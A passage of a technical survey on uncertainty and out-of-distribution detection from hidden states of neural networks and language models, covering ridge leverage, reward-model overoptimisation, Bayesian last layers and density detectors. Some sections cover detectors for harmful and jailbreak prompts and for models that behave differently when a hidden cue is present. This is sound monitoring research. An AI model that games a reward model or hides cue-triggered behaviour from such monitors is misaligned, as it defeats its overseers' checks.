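Here e is the last-layer hidden state for the prompt and answer together, and the sum covers both answers in every training pair. The constant b and the square root don't change the ranking, so a detector based on U would flag the same answers as one based on uncentred ridge leverage.

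If the network is infinitely wide, the error in the reward is provably at most U plus a constant, with high probability. The constant covers errors that come from the features instead of the final weights. In practice, b is tuned by trying four values of b², so U serves more as a ranking of answers than as a calibrated error bar.

#### What preference pairs can determine

The matrix M is built as if people had given every answer a numerical score, but preferences only provide information about differences between answers. Suppose the training data consist of one pair, with a preferred answer at (10, 1) and a rejected one at (10, −1). The first coordinate is the same for both, so the preference can't determine its weight. Yet with λ = 1, M is diagonal with entries 201 and 3, so the first coordinate counts as well covered. The leverage of the preferred answer is 0.83.

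Using the difference between the two answers, (0, 2), gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 5 instead. The same answer now scores 100.2, nearly all of it from the coordinate the preference didn't test. The better matrix depends on the purpose. M is closer to OOD detection because it measures whether the reward model was trained on similar answers, while the matrix of differences measures whether the preferences determine the reward.

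#### Does the score follow the reward model's errors?

Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with 13 billion parameters in place of human judgement, so that they would know the true reward. They used it to label the training pairs for a LLaMA reward model with 7 billion parameters, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. To provoke overoptimisation, they trained a policy against the smaller model for 1,500 steps without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They did this for two datasets, Anthropic HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts).

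On both datasets, U rose as the gap between the two models' rewards grew. The main comparison was an ensemble of three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, which measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Their disagreement followed the gap less closely, particularly on TL;DR, and using five models didn't help. Another comparison was a Gaussian process on the same hidden states, fitted to 2,000 examples. On TL;DR, its uncertainty started rising between steps 100 and 500, when the reward was still accurate, while U stayed low.

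These results appear only in plots. They are promising, but U and the reward gap both tend to increase during training, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated. A stronger test would check whether, among answers from the same training step, those with higher U have larger errors.

#### Does penalising uncertain answers help?

The simplest use of U is to subtract a multiple of it from each answer's reward. Their main method, AdvPO, instead penalises the policy's answers as a group. It averages their hidden states, subtracts the average for a set of reference answers, and applies the same formula to the difference g:

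penalty = b √(g^T M^-1 g).

If two answers deviate from the reference in opposite directions, their deviations cancel in the average, and so does AdvPO's penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is never more pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. Because AdvPO uses the average, it doesn't flag individual answers, so the per-answer penalty is the better guide to how leverage works as a detector.

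They compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR, this time with reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the first method named. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

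| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Per-answer penalty against no penalty | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| Per-answer penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5 to 31.0 | 64 to 26 |
| AdvPO against no penalty | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against reference answers with no penalty | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |

The per-answer penalty won 67 comparisons and lost 54 on Anthropic HH, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage on TL;DR is more convincing. The leverage score did better than the ensemble on both datasets, but the ensemble's models were less than half the size, so part of the difference may come from less accurate reward estimates rather than worse uncertainty estimates.

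Much of AdvPO's 75 to 18 win over the policy with no penalty comes from the reference answers. Both policies in the last row use the references, so that comparison isolates the effect of the uncertainty penalty. AdvPO's advantage there is smaller, and its statistical significance is only borderline on each dataset.

### Does a Bayesian linear head beat an ensemble?

The experiments with AdvPO used 2023 models and compared the leverage score mainly with one kind of ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) is a broader comparison of four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. It tests them on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on versions of Qwen3 already trained extensively as reward models.

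One of the four is a Bayesian linear head on the language model's hidden state z. Its uncertainty is √(z^T H^-1 z), where H is λI plus the sum of outer products of the differences between preferred and rejected answers. H is the second matrix in the example above. A full Laplace approximation would also weight each pair by how uncertain the preference was, as in the earlier discussion of logistic probes. *RewardUQ* omits these weights to save computation, which brings the score closer to ridge leverage. Omitting them also keeps confidently classified examples from hardly counting.

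(As printed, the formulas for the fit and the score use λ on different scales. The fit adds the penalty to the average loss over all pairs, while H adds λ to a sum over them. With 62,000 pairs, the score's penalty is in effect 62,000 times weaker than the fit's, so the score gives much more influence to directions with little variation.)

The alternatives are an ensemble of 20 small neural networks on the same hidden states, an ensemble of eight fine-tuned adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the language model), and a method that randomly switches off activations and measures how much the reward changes. The researchers trained every method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models.

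#### The ranking score

Their main measure begins by giving each answer an interval around its reward. A comparison counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and wrongly, and let CT and CF be the numbers of confident pairs among them. The ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

By this measure, the Bayesian linear head did best in most settings. It fell behind the ensemble of small networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets, so the paper doesn't recommend a single method. In the two models the paper examines most closely, all four methods gave similarly calibrated probabilities and intervals.

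The choice of starting model affected the results more than the choice of method. The linear head and the ensemble of small networks, which both keep the language model frozen, did much better on models that already had reward training. On the general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did worse than the two methods that also adjust the language model. This suggests that, for leverage, the quality of the hidden states can matter more than the formula applied to them.

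The ranking score is also a poor guide to OOD detection because it rewards accuracy so strongly. A model that ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and is confident about 400 of these and 20 of its mistakes scores 0.42. If it were confident about everything, it would still score 0.40. A model that ranked 900 pairs correctly and was confident about everything would score 0.62, although its intervals would contain no useful information about uncertainty.

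The width of the intervals also affects the result. *RewardUQ* uses half a standard deviation on either side for the linear head and two standard deviations for the ensemble of small networks. AUROC would not depend on the width.

The linear head can also overstate the uncertainty of comparisons that its training data determine well, because building a separate interval for each answer ignores uncertainty that cancels between them. In the two-coordinate example, the answers (10, 1) and (10, −1) each have an uncertainty of about 10, because the preferences don't determine the weight on the first coordinate, which is the same for both answers. That coordinate cancels when the two rewards are subtracted, so the uncertainty of their difference is only √(4/5), or about 0.9.

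### The missing test

A direct test would apply ridge leverage to a language model's hidden states and report how well it separates familiar text from labelled OOD text. Zhang and colleagues and *RewardUQ* both use a quadratic form that is nearly ridge leverage, but they evaluate it by reward errors, the quality of the trained policy or confident preferences. Wang and colleagues report AUROCs for OOD detection, but on image models and random noise.

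The reward model experiments already provide most of the data needed to test out-of-distribution detection directly. *RewardUQ* uses training and test pairs from different collections, so anyone with the hidden states could compare uncertainty scores on RewardBench with those on held-out pairs from the training collection. For AdvPO, one could check whether leverage distinguishes answers generated early in training from answers to the same prompts generated late in training. Neither comparison would require new human labels.

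Plain ridge leverage has no measured AUROC on text. The best available evidence is that a nearly identical score rose with a reward model's errors as a policy moved away from the training data.

### Last layers that learn their variance

The methods so far compute uncertainty after the network is trained. Another line of work, mostly from before 2025, trains the network with a Bayesian last layer. In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) learn the mean w̄ and covariance S of the final weights by gradient descent, together with the rest of the network. For regression, the predictive variance at features φ is φ^T S φ + σ², the same form as for a Bayesian linear probe.

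The training objective is a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. For each example it contains the usual log-likelihood of the label at the mean weights, minus a cost for uncertainty in the prediction:

log N(y | w̄^T φ, σ²) − φ^T S φ / (2σ²).

The objective also subtracts a term that keeps the distribution of the weights close to the prior. The cost alone would push S to zero, and the prior term prevents this. With fixed features and the prior N(0, τ²I), the best S balances the two. Setting the derivative of the whole objective with respect to S to zero gives

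S^-1 = G/σ² + I/τ²,

where G is the Gram matrix of the features. This is exactly the posterior covariance from Bayesian linear regression, so φ^T S φ equals σ² times the ridge leverage.

Harrison and colleagues offer a version for frozen features, which should therefore converge to ridge leverage for a regression probe. Computing G in one pass gives the same answer without gradient descent. The learned version is useful mainly when the features change during training, because G would then be out of date after every step. It works with small batches and adds little computation to ordinary training.

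Classification behaves differently. Their bound for classifiers gives each class k its own covariance S_k. Applying the same derivation to it, again with fixed features, gives

S_k^-1 = Σ p_ik φ_i φ_i^T + I/τ²,

where p_ik is approximately the probability that the model assigns to class k for training example i. An example with a probability of 0.99 for its class therefore has a weight of 0.99 in that class's matrix. In the Laplace approximation from earlier, its weight would be about 0.01. The scores are thus much less likely to lose their information about the training data as the classifier becomes confident. But an example hardly counts in the matrices of the other classes, so the analyst has to choose which class's variance to use as the detector.

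Harrison and colleagues report that their layers improved accuracy, calibration and OOD detection over the baselines across regression and classification. These gains may not carry over to a probe on a frozen language model, because jointly trained features can differ from those of an ordinary network. Harrison and colleagues also warn that training flexible features on the exact marginal likelihood can make the posterior much too narrow, though in their experience the randomness of training on small batches prevents this.

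#### Random features

SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, is an older method that changes the features as well as the last layer. Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. It uses spectral normalisation, which the previous section described as a remedy for feature collapse, and then passes the last hidden state h through D random cosine functions:

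φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + c).

The entries of W and c are random numbers that stay fixed during training. If their distribution is suitable, the inner product φ(h)^T φ(h′) is close to the RBF kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). A linear model on φ therefore approximates a Gaussian process with that kernel, and the model's predictive variance can be high in a gap between clusters.

For two classes, SNGP's variance is φ^T S φ, with

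S^-1 = I + Σ p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_i^T.

This is the logistic probe's variance from earlier, with φ in place of h and a prior variance of 1. The length of φ is always close to 1, so a hidden state doesn't get a high score just for being long. But training examples with confident predictions still have little effect on the variance. If 100 training examples share the same hidden state and each has a predicted probability of 0.99, they reduce the variance there from 1 to only 0.50. Without the weights p_i(1 − p_i), they would reduce it to 0.01.

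An analyst could also use the random features without the rest of SNGP, by applying them to a language model's frozen hidden states and computing ordinary ridge leverage from φ. This would approximate the RBF score from the discussion of density without storing the training states. With d and D both equal to 4,096, scoring a state would take about 34 million multiplications, compared with roughly 140 million for the exact kernel version with 10,000 training states.

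The approximation with D random features is still a linear regression with D weights. Its predictive variance therefore becomes small everywhere once the training data cover all D directions well, as it does for a plain linear probe. An analyst who adds many more training states may need more random features too, and should check that held-out OOD examples still score higher than familiar ones.

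## How do these detectors compare with separately fitted density models?

Ridge leverage summarises the training states with one ellipsoid, while a separately fitted density model can represent several clusters and the empty space between them. Recent tests on frozen models suggest that this extra detail matters less as the models grow. But a single ellipsoid still fails on some inputs, and it often does worse than chance on requests for harmful content. Density models usually take more compute to fit and more memory to store, and unlike leverage, they don't measure how uncertain the probe's prediction is.

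### Several centres instead of one

A class-conditional Mahalanobis score gives each class of training examples its own mean, μ_c. All classes share one covariance matrix, C_w, which the analyst computes from the deviations of the states from their own class means. The score of a new state is its squared distance to the nearest mean:

min over c of (h − μ_c)^T C_w^-1 (h − μ_c).

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) traces this score to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues. The score can detect gaps that leverage misses. If the earlier training states −11 and −9 form one class and 9 and 11 form another, the class means are −10 and 10 and the shared variance is 1. A state of 10 then scores 0, and a state of 0, in the gap, scores 100. Leverage is 0.50 at 10 and 0.25 at 0. A regression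 probe has no classes, but the analyst could group the training states by source or with a clustering algorithm.

A Gaussian mixture also gives each cluster its own covariance S_c. Its density is

p(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, S_c),

where π_c is the share of training states in cluster c, and the score is −log p(h). With labels, fitting takes one pass over the data. Without them, the usual algorithm alternates between assigning states to clusters and re-estimating each cluster.

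Fitting a separate covariance for each cluster requires much more data. With 4,096 activations per state and ten clusters, the covariances contain 84 million distinct numbers, while 10,000 training states contain only 41 million. If each cluster has 1,000 states, none of the ten covariances can be inverted without a regulariser.

Extra centres also help less in high dimensions. Suppose two clusters have variance 1 in every direction and centres 20 units apart, and OOD states have the same variance but are centred on the midpoint. The detector uses the exact means and covariances. In 10 dimensions, the class-conditional score has an AUROC of 1.00, against 0.43 for a single ellipsoid. In 4,096 dimensions, the AUROCs are about 0.74 and 0.50. Being centred on the midpoint raises an OOD state's squared distance to the nearest centre by about 84, but variation in the other directions gives the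 squared distance a standard deviation of about 90. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, but Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same variance, so without a penalty the low-variance directions add as much noise as the high-variance ones.

### Comparison with background data

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second squared distance, D₀², which uses the mean and covariance of some background data:

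D²(h) − D₀²(h).

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2025) describes a version for language models that uses general text, such as the web pages in C4, as the background. For a classifier, the background can be the pooled training data from all classes. D₀² is then the single-Gaussian score, which ranks states in the same order as leverage.

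Subtracting D₀² cancels deviations that are also common in the background. Suppose the familiar states have variances of 100 and 1 in two coordinates, and the background has a variance of 100 in both. The states (30, 0) and (0, 3) each have a D² of 9, so D² alone can't distinguish them. But the first also has a D₀² of 9, which gives a relative score of 0, while the second has a D₀² of 0.09 and a relative score of 8.91. The second state is more suspicious because familiar states vary much less in that direction than background states do.

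For two Gaussians, the relative score is twice the logarithm of the ratio of background density to familiar density, plus a constant. Zhang and Wischik recommend this kind of ratio, and it works well if the background resembles the OOD inputs. It can fail on inputs unlike either dataset. If the familiar variance in some direction is 4 and the background variance is 1, a state 10 units from both means in that direction scores 25 − 100 = −75, which makes it look extremely familiar.

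### Neighbours and kernels

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the training states and scores a new state by its distance to the k-th closest one. With k = 1, the two-cluster example gives a state of 10 a score of 1 and a state of 0 a score of 9. The score also gives a rough estimate of the local density, which is k/n divided by the volume of a ball whose radius is the score.

A nearest-neighbour detector assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but in high dimensions it can, like leverage, rate the empty centre as more familiar than ordinary states. If 4,096 activations vary independently with variance 1, two familiar states are typically about 90 units apart, while the centre is only about 64 units from each.

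Kernel PCA looks for the main directions of variation after a kernel has implicitly expanded the features, so it can follow curved shapes. The version that Vazhentsev and colleagues describe, robust density estimation, has three steps:

1. Compute the kernel values between training states and keep each state's coordinates along the main directions.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of those coordinates from the most compact subset of the data, ignoring the rest.
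3. Score new states by their Mahalanobis distance in the reduced space.

The second step helps when a collection of English questions accidentally includes a few pages of code. The code would probably fall outside the compact subset, so later code would still look unusual. However, with an RBF kernel, a state far from all the training data has kernel values near zero. All such states therefore land on nearly the same point in the reduced space, and that point may not be far from the familiar ones.

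### Flows and diffusion models

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network f that turns hidden states into a standard Gaussian. Its log density is

log p(h) = log N(f(h); 0, I) + log |det J(h)|,

where J contains the derivatives of f, and the second term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around h. A flow with only a linear transformation is a single Gaussian, so the benefit comes entirely from the curved part of f.

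A diffusion model learns to remove noise by predicting the random noise added to hidden states during training. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) use such a model to move a hidden state smoothly towards a Gaussian while tracking the change in volume. They add up these changes to get the log density, as in a flow. They also tried a shortcut that scores only the Gaussian density of the end point.

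Barkley and colleagues avoid computing a density. Their detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on hidden states, which provides the gradient s(h) of the log density after adding noise with standard deviation σ. It then computes

T(h) = ‖s(h)‖² / κ(h),

where κ is minus the sum of the second derivatives of the log density. A one-dimensional density estimate, fitted to the values of T on familiar states, converts T into a score. Unusually low values of T therefore count as suspicious, as well as unusually high ones.

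If the states followed a single Gaussian with mean m and covariance C, κ would be constant, and T would be proportional to

(h − m)^T (C + σ²I)^-2 (h − m).

This closely resembles ridge leverage, with the noise variance σ² as the penalty. The power is −2 instead of −1, so deviations in weak directions have even more influence. ReSCOPED can outperform an ellipsoid only to the extent that the gradient and curvature depart from this Gaussian pattern.

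### What each detector costs

The figures in the table are for 10,000 training states with 4,096 activations each, ten classes or clusters, and 100 kernel PCA directions. Storage is in millions of numbers, and computation is in millions of multiplications except for the neural networks.

| Detector | Data needed | Storage | Cost per input | Main settings | Detects gaps between clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
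| Ridge leverage | Familiar states | 8.4 | 8.4 | λ | No |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | Familiar states with class labels | 8.4 | 8.4 | Classes, λ | Yes, between classes |
| Relative Mahalanobis, one mean each | Familiar and background states | 17 | 17 | Background, two penalties | Only if background data fill the gap |
| Gaussian mixture | Many familiar states per cluster | 84 | 84 | Number of clusters, regulariser | Yes |
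| Nearest neighbours | Familiar states | 41 | 41 | k, distance measure | Yes |
| Kernel PCA | Familiar states | 42 | 42 | Kernel, number of directions | Depends on the kernel |
| Flow | Enough familiar states to train a network | Network weights | One network pass and a determinant | Architecture, training time | Yes |
| Diffusion density | Enough familiar states to train a network | Network weights | Many network passes | Architecture, training time, solver | Yes |
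| ReSCOPED | Enough familiar states to train a network | About 8 | One network pass and one derivative calculation | Noise level, architecture | Yes |

"Yes" means that the detector can represent a gap, not that it will find one in high dimensions.

All these scores take little compute compared with running a language model, though the diffusion density is much slower than the others. Järve and colleagues computed it with 50 solver steps, using a method that normally needs four network evaluations per step. Training the diffusion model took about 200 minutes on a GPU for the smaller datasets and 1,130 for the largest, while fitting a simple Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop CPU. ReSCOPED trains in two minutes and adds about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt for a language model with 2,560 activations.

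### Density against predictive variance

The most direct comparison of a density model with a Bayesian last layer is *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues asked whether SNGP performs well because of its random-feature Gaussian process or just because of the spectral normalisation of its features. Their method, DDU, trains an image classifier with spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer, then fits a Gaussian mixture to the features, with one component per class. *probly* (2026) still describes DDU in the same form.

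The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 runs. The ensemble averages the predictions of five networks.

| Familiar images | OOD images | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.789 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. DDU beat SNGP in every row, though only barely in the second. But SNGP's score was the entropy of its averaged class probabilities, which is high whenever the probabilities are spread over several classes, as they are for ambiguous familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones. The comparison therefore shows that a feature density can beat total predictive uncertainty, but it did not test the epistemic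 variance alone.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguity by using each method to choose which handwritten digits to label next from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits, while choosing by the entropy of an ordinary classifier never gave more than about 50%. Leverage should share this advantage over entropy because it doesn't use the labels.

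The density model's performance also depended heavily on the features. On a difficult test with ImageNet photographs, DDU had an AUROC of 0.594 with a network that had residual connections, compared with 0.555 for an ensemble of three such networks. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections to guard against feature collapse, DDU fell to 0.517 and the ensemble reached 0.566.

### Does a more flexible density detect more?

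Järve and colleagues give a theoretical reason to want an accurate estimate of p(h), the density of familiar states. If OOD states are equally likely everywhere that familiar states can occur, the ratio of OOD density to familiar density is a constant divided by p(h). Ranking states with lower p(h) as more likely to be OOD then gives the highest AUROC any score could achieve.

But the assumption depends on the coordinates. Under a standard normal distribution, the density is 0.352 at 0.5 and 0.054 at 2. If a smooth transformation stretches the line tenfold around 0.5 and leaves it unchanged around 2, the densities become 0.035 and 0.054, so their order reverses even though the data are the same. Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation always makes the OOD data uniform, but they don't prove it, and nobody could find that transformation without knowing the OOD data.

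They tested their diffusion density on features from ResNet-18, an image classifier. The AUROCs below average over several near-OOD or far-OOD datasets.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
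| Single Gaussian, no correlations | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.658 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion density was far better than the simple Gaussian and nearly matched the best methods. On ImageNet-200, it was close to chance on near-OOD images and worse than the Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suggest that the network was too small or needed more training. On CIFAR-100, the densities of test images had drifted away from those of training images, and they suspect overfitting. An analyst with no OOD examples might notice the drift on CIFAR-100 by comparing training and held-out scores, but could easily miss the problem on ImageNet-200.

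The Gaussian in this comparison ignores correlations between activations, so it approximates leverage poorly. The mixture did worse than the single Gaussian in all four columns, so added flexibility alone did not improve detection.

#### Frozen vision and language models

Barkley and colleagues provide a much better test of leverage. Their global score uses one mean and the covariance C + λI, with no class labels, so it ranks every input exactly as ridge leverage with an intercept does when the ridge penalty is λ times the number of training states. Its AUROCs on language models are therefore also AUROCs for centred ridge leverage on text, which the experiments on predictive variance did not provide.

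Both language tests average the hidden states over each text. The first uses CLINC150, a set of requests to an assistant, and its OOD examples are requests of a kind missing from the training data. The second treats sentences from SST, a collection of film reviews, as in-distribution and text from other collections as OOD.

| Model | CLINC150, global | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, global | SST, ReSCOPED |
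|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

With the largest model, the two detectors were practically equal. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve. But on SST, the gap closed because ReSCOPED improved enough to match the global score. The global score was slightly higher with BERT, a much older model, than with any version of Qwen3. On CLINC150, the two scores were already level at the smallest Qwen3 size, and both improved as the model grew.

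The two detectors also converge in the vision results as the model grows. With ImageNet-200 as the familiar data and two near-OOD datasets, the average AUROCs for the global score and ReSCOPED were 0.707 and 0.614 on the smallest DINOv3 image model, 0.797 and 0.834 on the middle one, and 0.887 and 0.882 on the largest. The better detector changed with each increase in size, so an analyst couldn't have predicted it from model size.

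When Barkley and colleagues compared photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the scores for familiar images spread out as the model grew, so the familiar states didn't simply become more Gaussian. But the OOD images moved even further from the centre, which would explain why one ellipsoid can work well even when it describes the data's shape badly. The evidence covers language models of up to 4 billion parameters and only one local detector, so it doesn't show that a good nearest-neighbour or mixture score would also converge with leverage. It also involves no probe, so it doesn't show whether predictions on the flagged inputs were wrong.

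#### More shape, more fitting error

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, tried to detect harmful prompts by modelling only safe ones. They compared many detectors on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. One baseline, a mixture of eight Gaussians with a shared covariance, had an AUROC within 0.004 of that of plain Mahalanobis distance on all 12 benchmarks for which they report both. The extra centres made almost no difference, which fits the calculation for clusters in many dimensions.

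Nearest neighbours helped more. On six benchmarks of toxic or hateful text, their AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for Mahalanobis distance. (Relative Mahalanobis distance did poorly too, but its background was the same safe data from which a random subset supplied the familiar statistics. The two estimates should nearly cancel, so this was hardly a fair test.)

T3, the main method in *Trust The Typical*, also uses neighbours. It draws a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's k nearest neighbours. Its first two measures are whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many it falls inside. For the other two, T3 draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k nearest neighbours among the other *test* prompts, then checks whether any safe reference prompts fall inside and counts them. T3 computes all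 four measures with three embedding models, then fits a density model or a similar one-class detector to the resulting 12 numbers.

T3 had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99 on the toxicity benchmarks, but its last two measures need a batch of test prompts. If harmful prompts in a batch resemble one another, their balls will be small and contain few safe prompts. A lone harmful prompt in ordinary traffic wouldn't give the same signal. With only the two measures that work on single prompts, T3 wrongly flagged between 21% and 35% of safe prompts on four benchmarks when it caught 95% of harmful ones, up from at most about 2% with all the measures. Its AUROC was still about 0.95 to 0.97, far above the single-ellipsoid results, although some of the advantage may come from using three embedding models instead of one.

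Ganguly and colleagues also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids that followed the local covariance of each neighbourhood. The ellipsoids became extremely elongated, distances became unstable and performance approached chance, even though ellipsoids should in principle describe the data better. Estimating a covariance requires many more points than estimating a radius, and a small neighbourhood has too few. Leverage uses every training state to estimate one matrix, so its description of the data is crude but comparatively stable.

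### When OOD inputs look more familiar than familiar ones

A density model can also fit its training data well and still give OOD inputs a higher density. Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.091 for the likelihood of a pixel-space diffusion model, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and house numbers as OOD. The model therefore nearly always assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood. Järve and colleagues attribute such failures partly to low-level image statistics and partly to high-dimensional data rarely falling where the density is highest.

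Hidden states avoid much of this problem. The diffusion density on ResNet-18 features reached 0.933 on the same pair of datasets, and the global score on DINOv3 features was between 0.983 and 0.997. But the problem can return with text. Ganguly and colleagues report these AUROCs on six collections of adversarial or harmful prompts, with safe prompts as the familiar data:

| Benchmark | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | T3, one-class detector |
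|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.425 | 0.958 |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.608 |
| HarmBench | 0.415 | 0.560 | 0.810 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.672 | 0.862 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.224 | 0.379 | 0.759 |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0.450 | 0.580 |

Mahalanobis distance performed worse than chance on five of the six. An AUROC of 0.224 means a random harmful prompt was closer to the centre than a random safe prompt 78% of the time. The safe collection combined varied instructions from several sources, so many of its prompts were probably more unusual in style and topic than a short harmful request. Leverage computed from the same embeddings would very likely fail in the same way.

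Reversing the score would have helped here but harmed detection of toxic text, where Mahalanobis distance scored above 0.5. A density model fitted to the scores, as in T3 and ReSCOPED, can flag both unusually low and unusually high values. The analyst can do the same with leverage by setting both a lower and an upper threshold, but must then split the allowed false alarms between them.

The benchmark also tests a distinction that novelty can't always detect, because a harmful request can use familiar words and sentence structures, and a safe request can be very strange. Ganguly and colleagues treated preferred replies from a human-preference dataset as familiar and rejected replies as OOD, and every method performed close to chance. The preferred replies themselves contained toxic material, and the two kinds of reply were sometimes almost identical. Nearly every method, including the simple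 ones, worked well when the familiar data were mathematical problems and the OOD data concerned topics such as cooking or philosophy.

### Token scores and anomalous behaviour

Vazhentsev and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to judge whether a language model's answers were true. Earlier attempts had scored the average hidden state of a whole answer and done worse than trivial baselines. This study instead scored each token separately and averaged the scores. At every layer, the mean and covariance were estimated from tokens in answers that met a standard of correctness, so a small distance means that a token's hidden state is similar to those in the model's good answers.

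Scoring each token before averaging preserves information about single tokens. Suppose an answer has 500 independent tokens with 4,096 Gaussian activations each, and one token's squared distance is 2,000 above normal. If the token scores are averaged, that token raises the average by 4, which is about one standard deviation. If the hidden states are averaged first, it also raises the squared distance by 4, but the standard deviation is about 90, so the change is too small to detect. Tokens in real answers depend on each other, so the actual advantage is smaller.

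The full method compresses the scores from all layers into ten numbers and trains a linear regression on them to predict the quality of the answer. The regression can learn that a greater distance is a good sign in some layers and a bad one in others, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a direction. Vazhentsev and colleagues report substantial improvements over existing methods across 11 datasets. But training requires answers of known quality, and an untrue answer need not be OOD. The results support using distances as inputs to a supervised detector, but they don't establish that large distances alone reveal unfamiliar text.

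The research group EleutherAI found more mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on models trained to behave differently when the prompt contained a particular cue. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked well across all models and tasks. A change in behaviour may alter only a small part of the hidden state, and a richer density model doesn't necessarily give that part more weight.

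### What leverage keeps

Leverage computed with the probe's own λ is proportional to the epistemic variance of the probe's prediction, whereas a density score has no fixed relation to the probe's error. If the label is linear in h, a user who rejects activations because a density model flags the gap between two clusters will discard some of the probe's better predictions.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that in mixture models, the parameters that best describe the density of the features are generally not the ones that best predict the labels, so their method, DDU, uses a separate model for each purpose. A ridge probe needs only one model, because the same matrix is used to compute its weights and its error bars.

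Density and leverage also respond differently to unbalanced training data. Suppose a probe has 1,000 French and 1,000 English training questions, and the analyst adds 98,000 more English ones. The French share falls from 50% to 1%, so the estimated density around typical French questions falls by a factor of about 50. The probe has lost no information about French, and the leverage of a French question can't rise, because adding training data never increases the epistemic variance. Even so, leverage could still flag most French questions if the analyst resets the threshold to flag 5% of a held-out set that is now 99% English.
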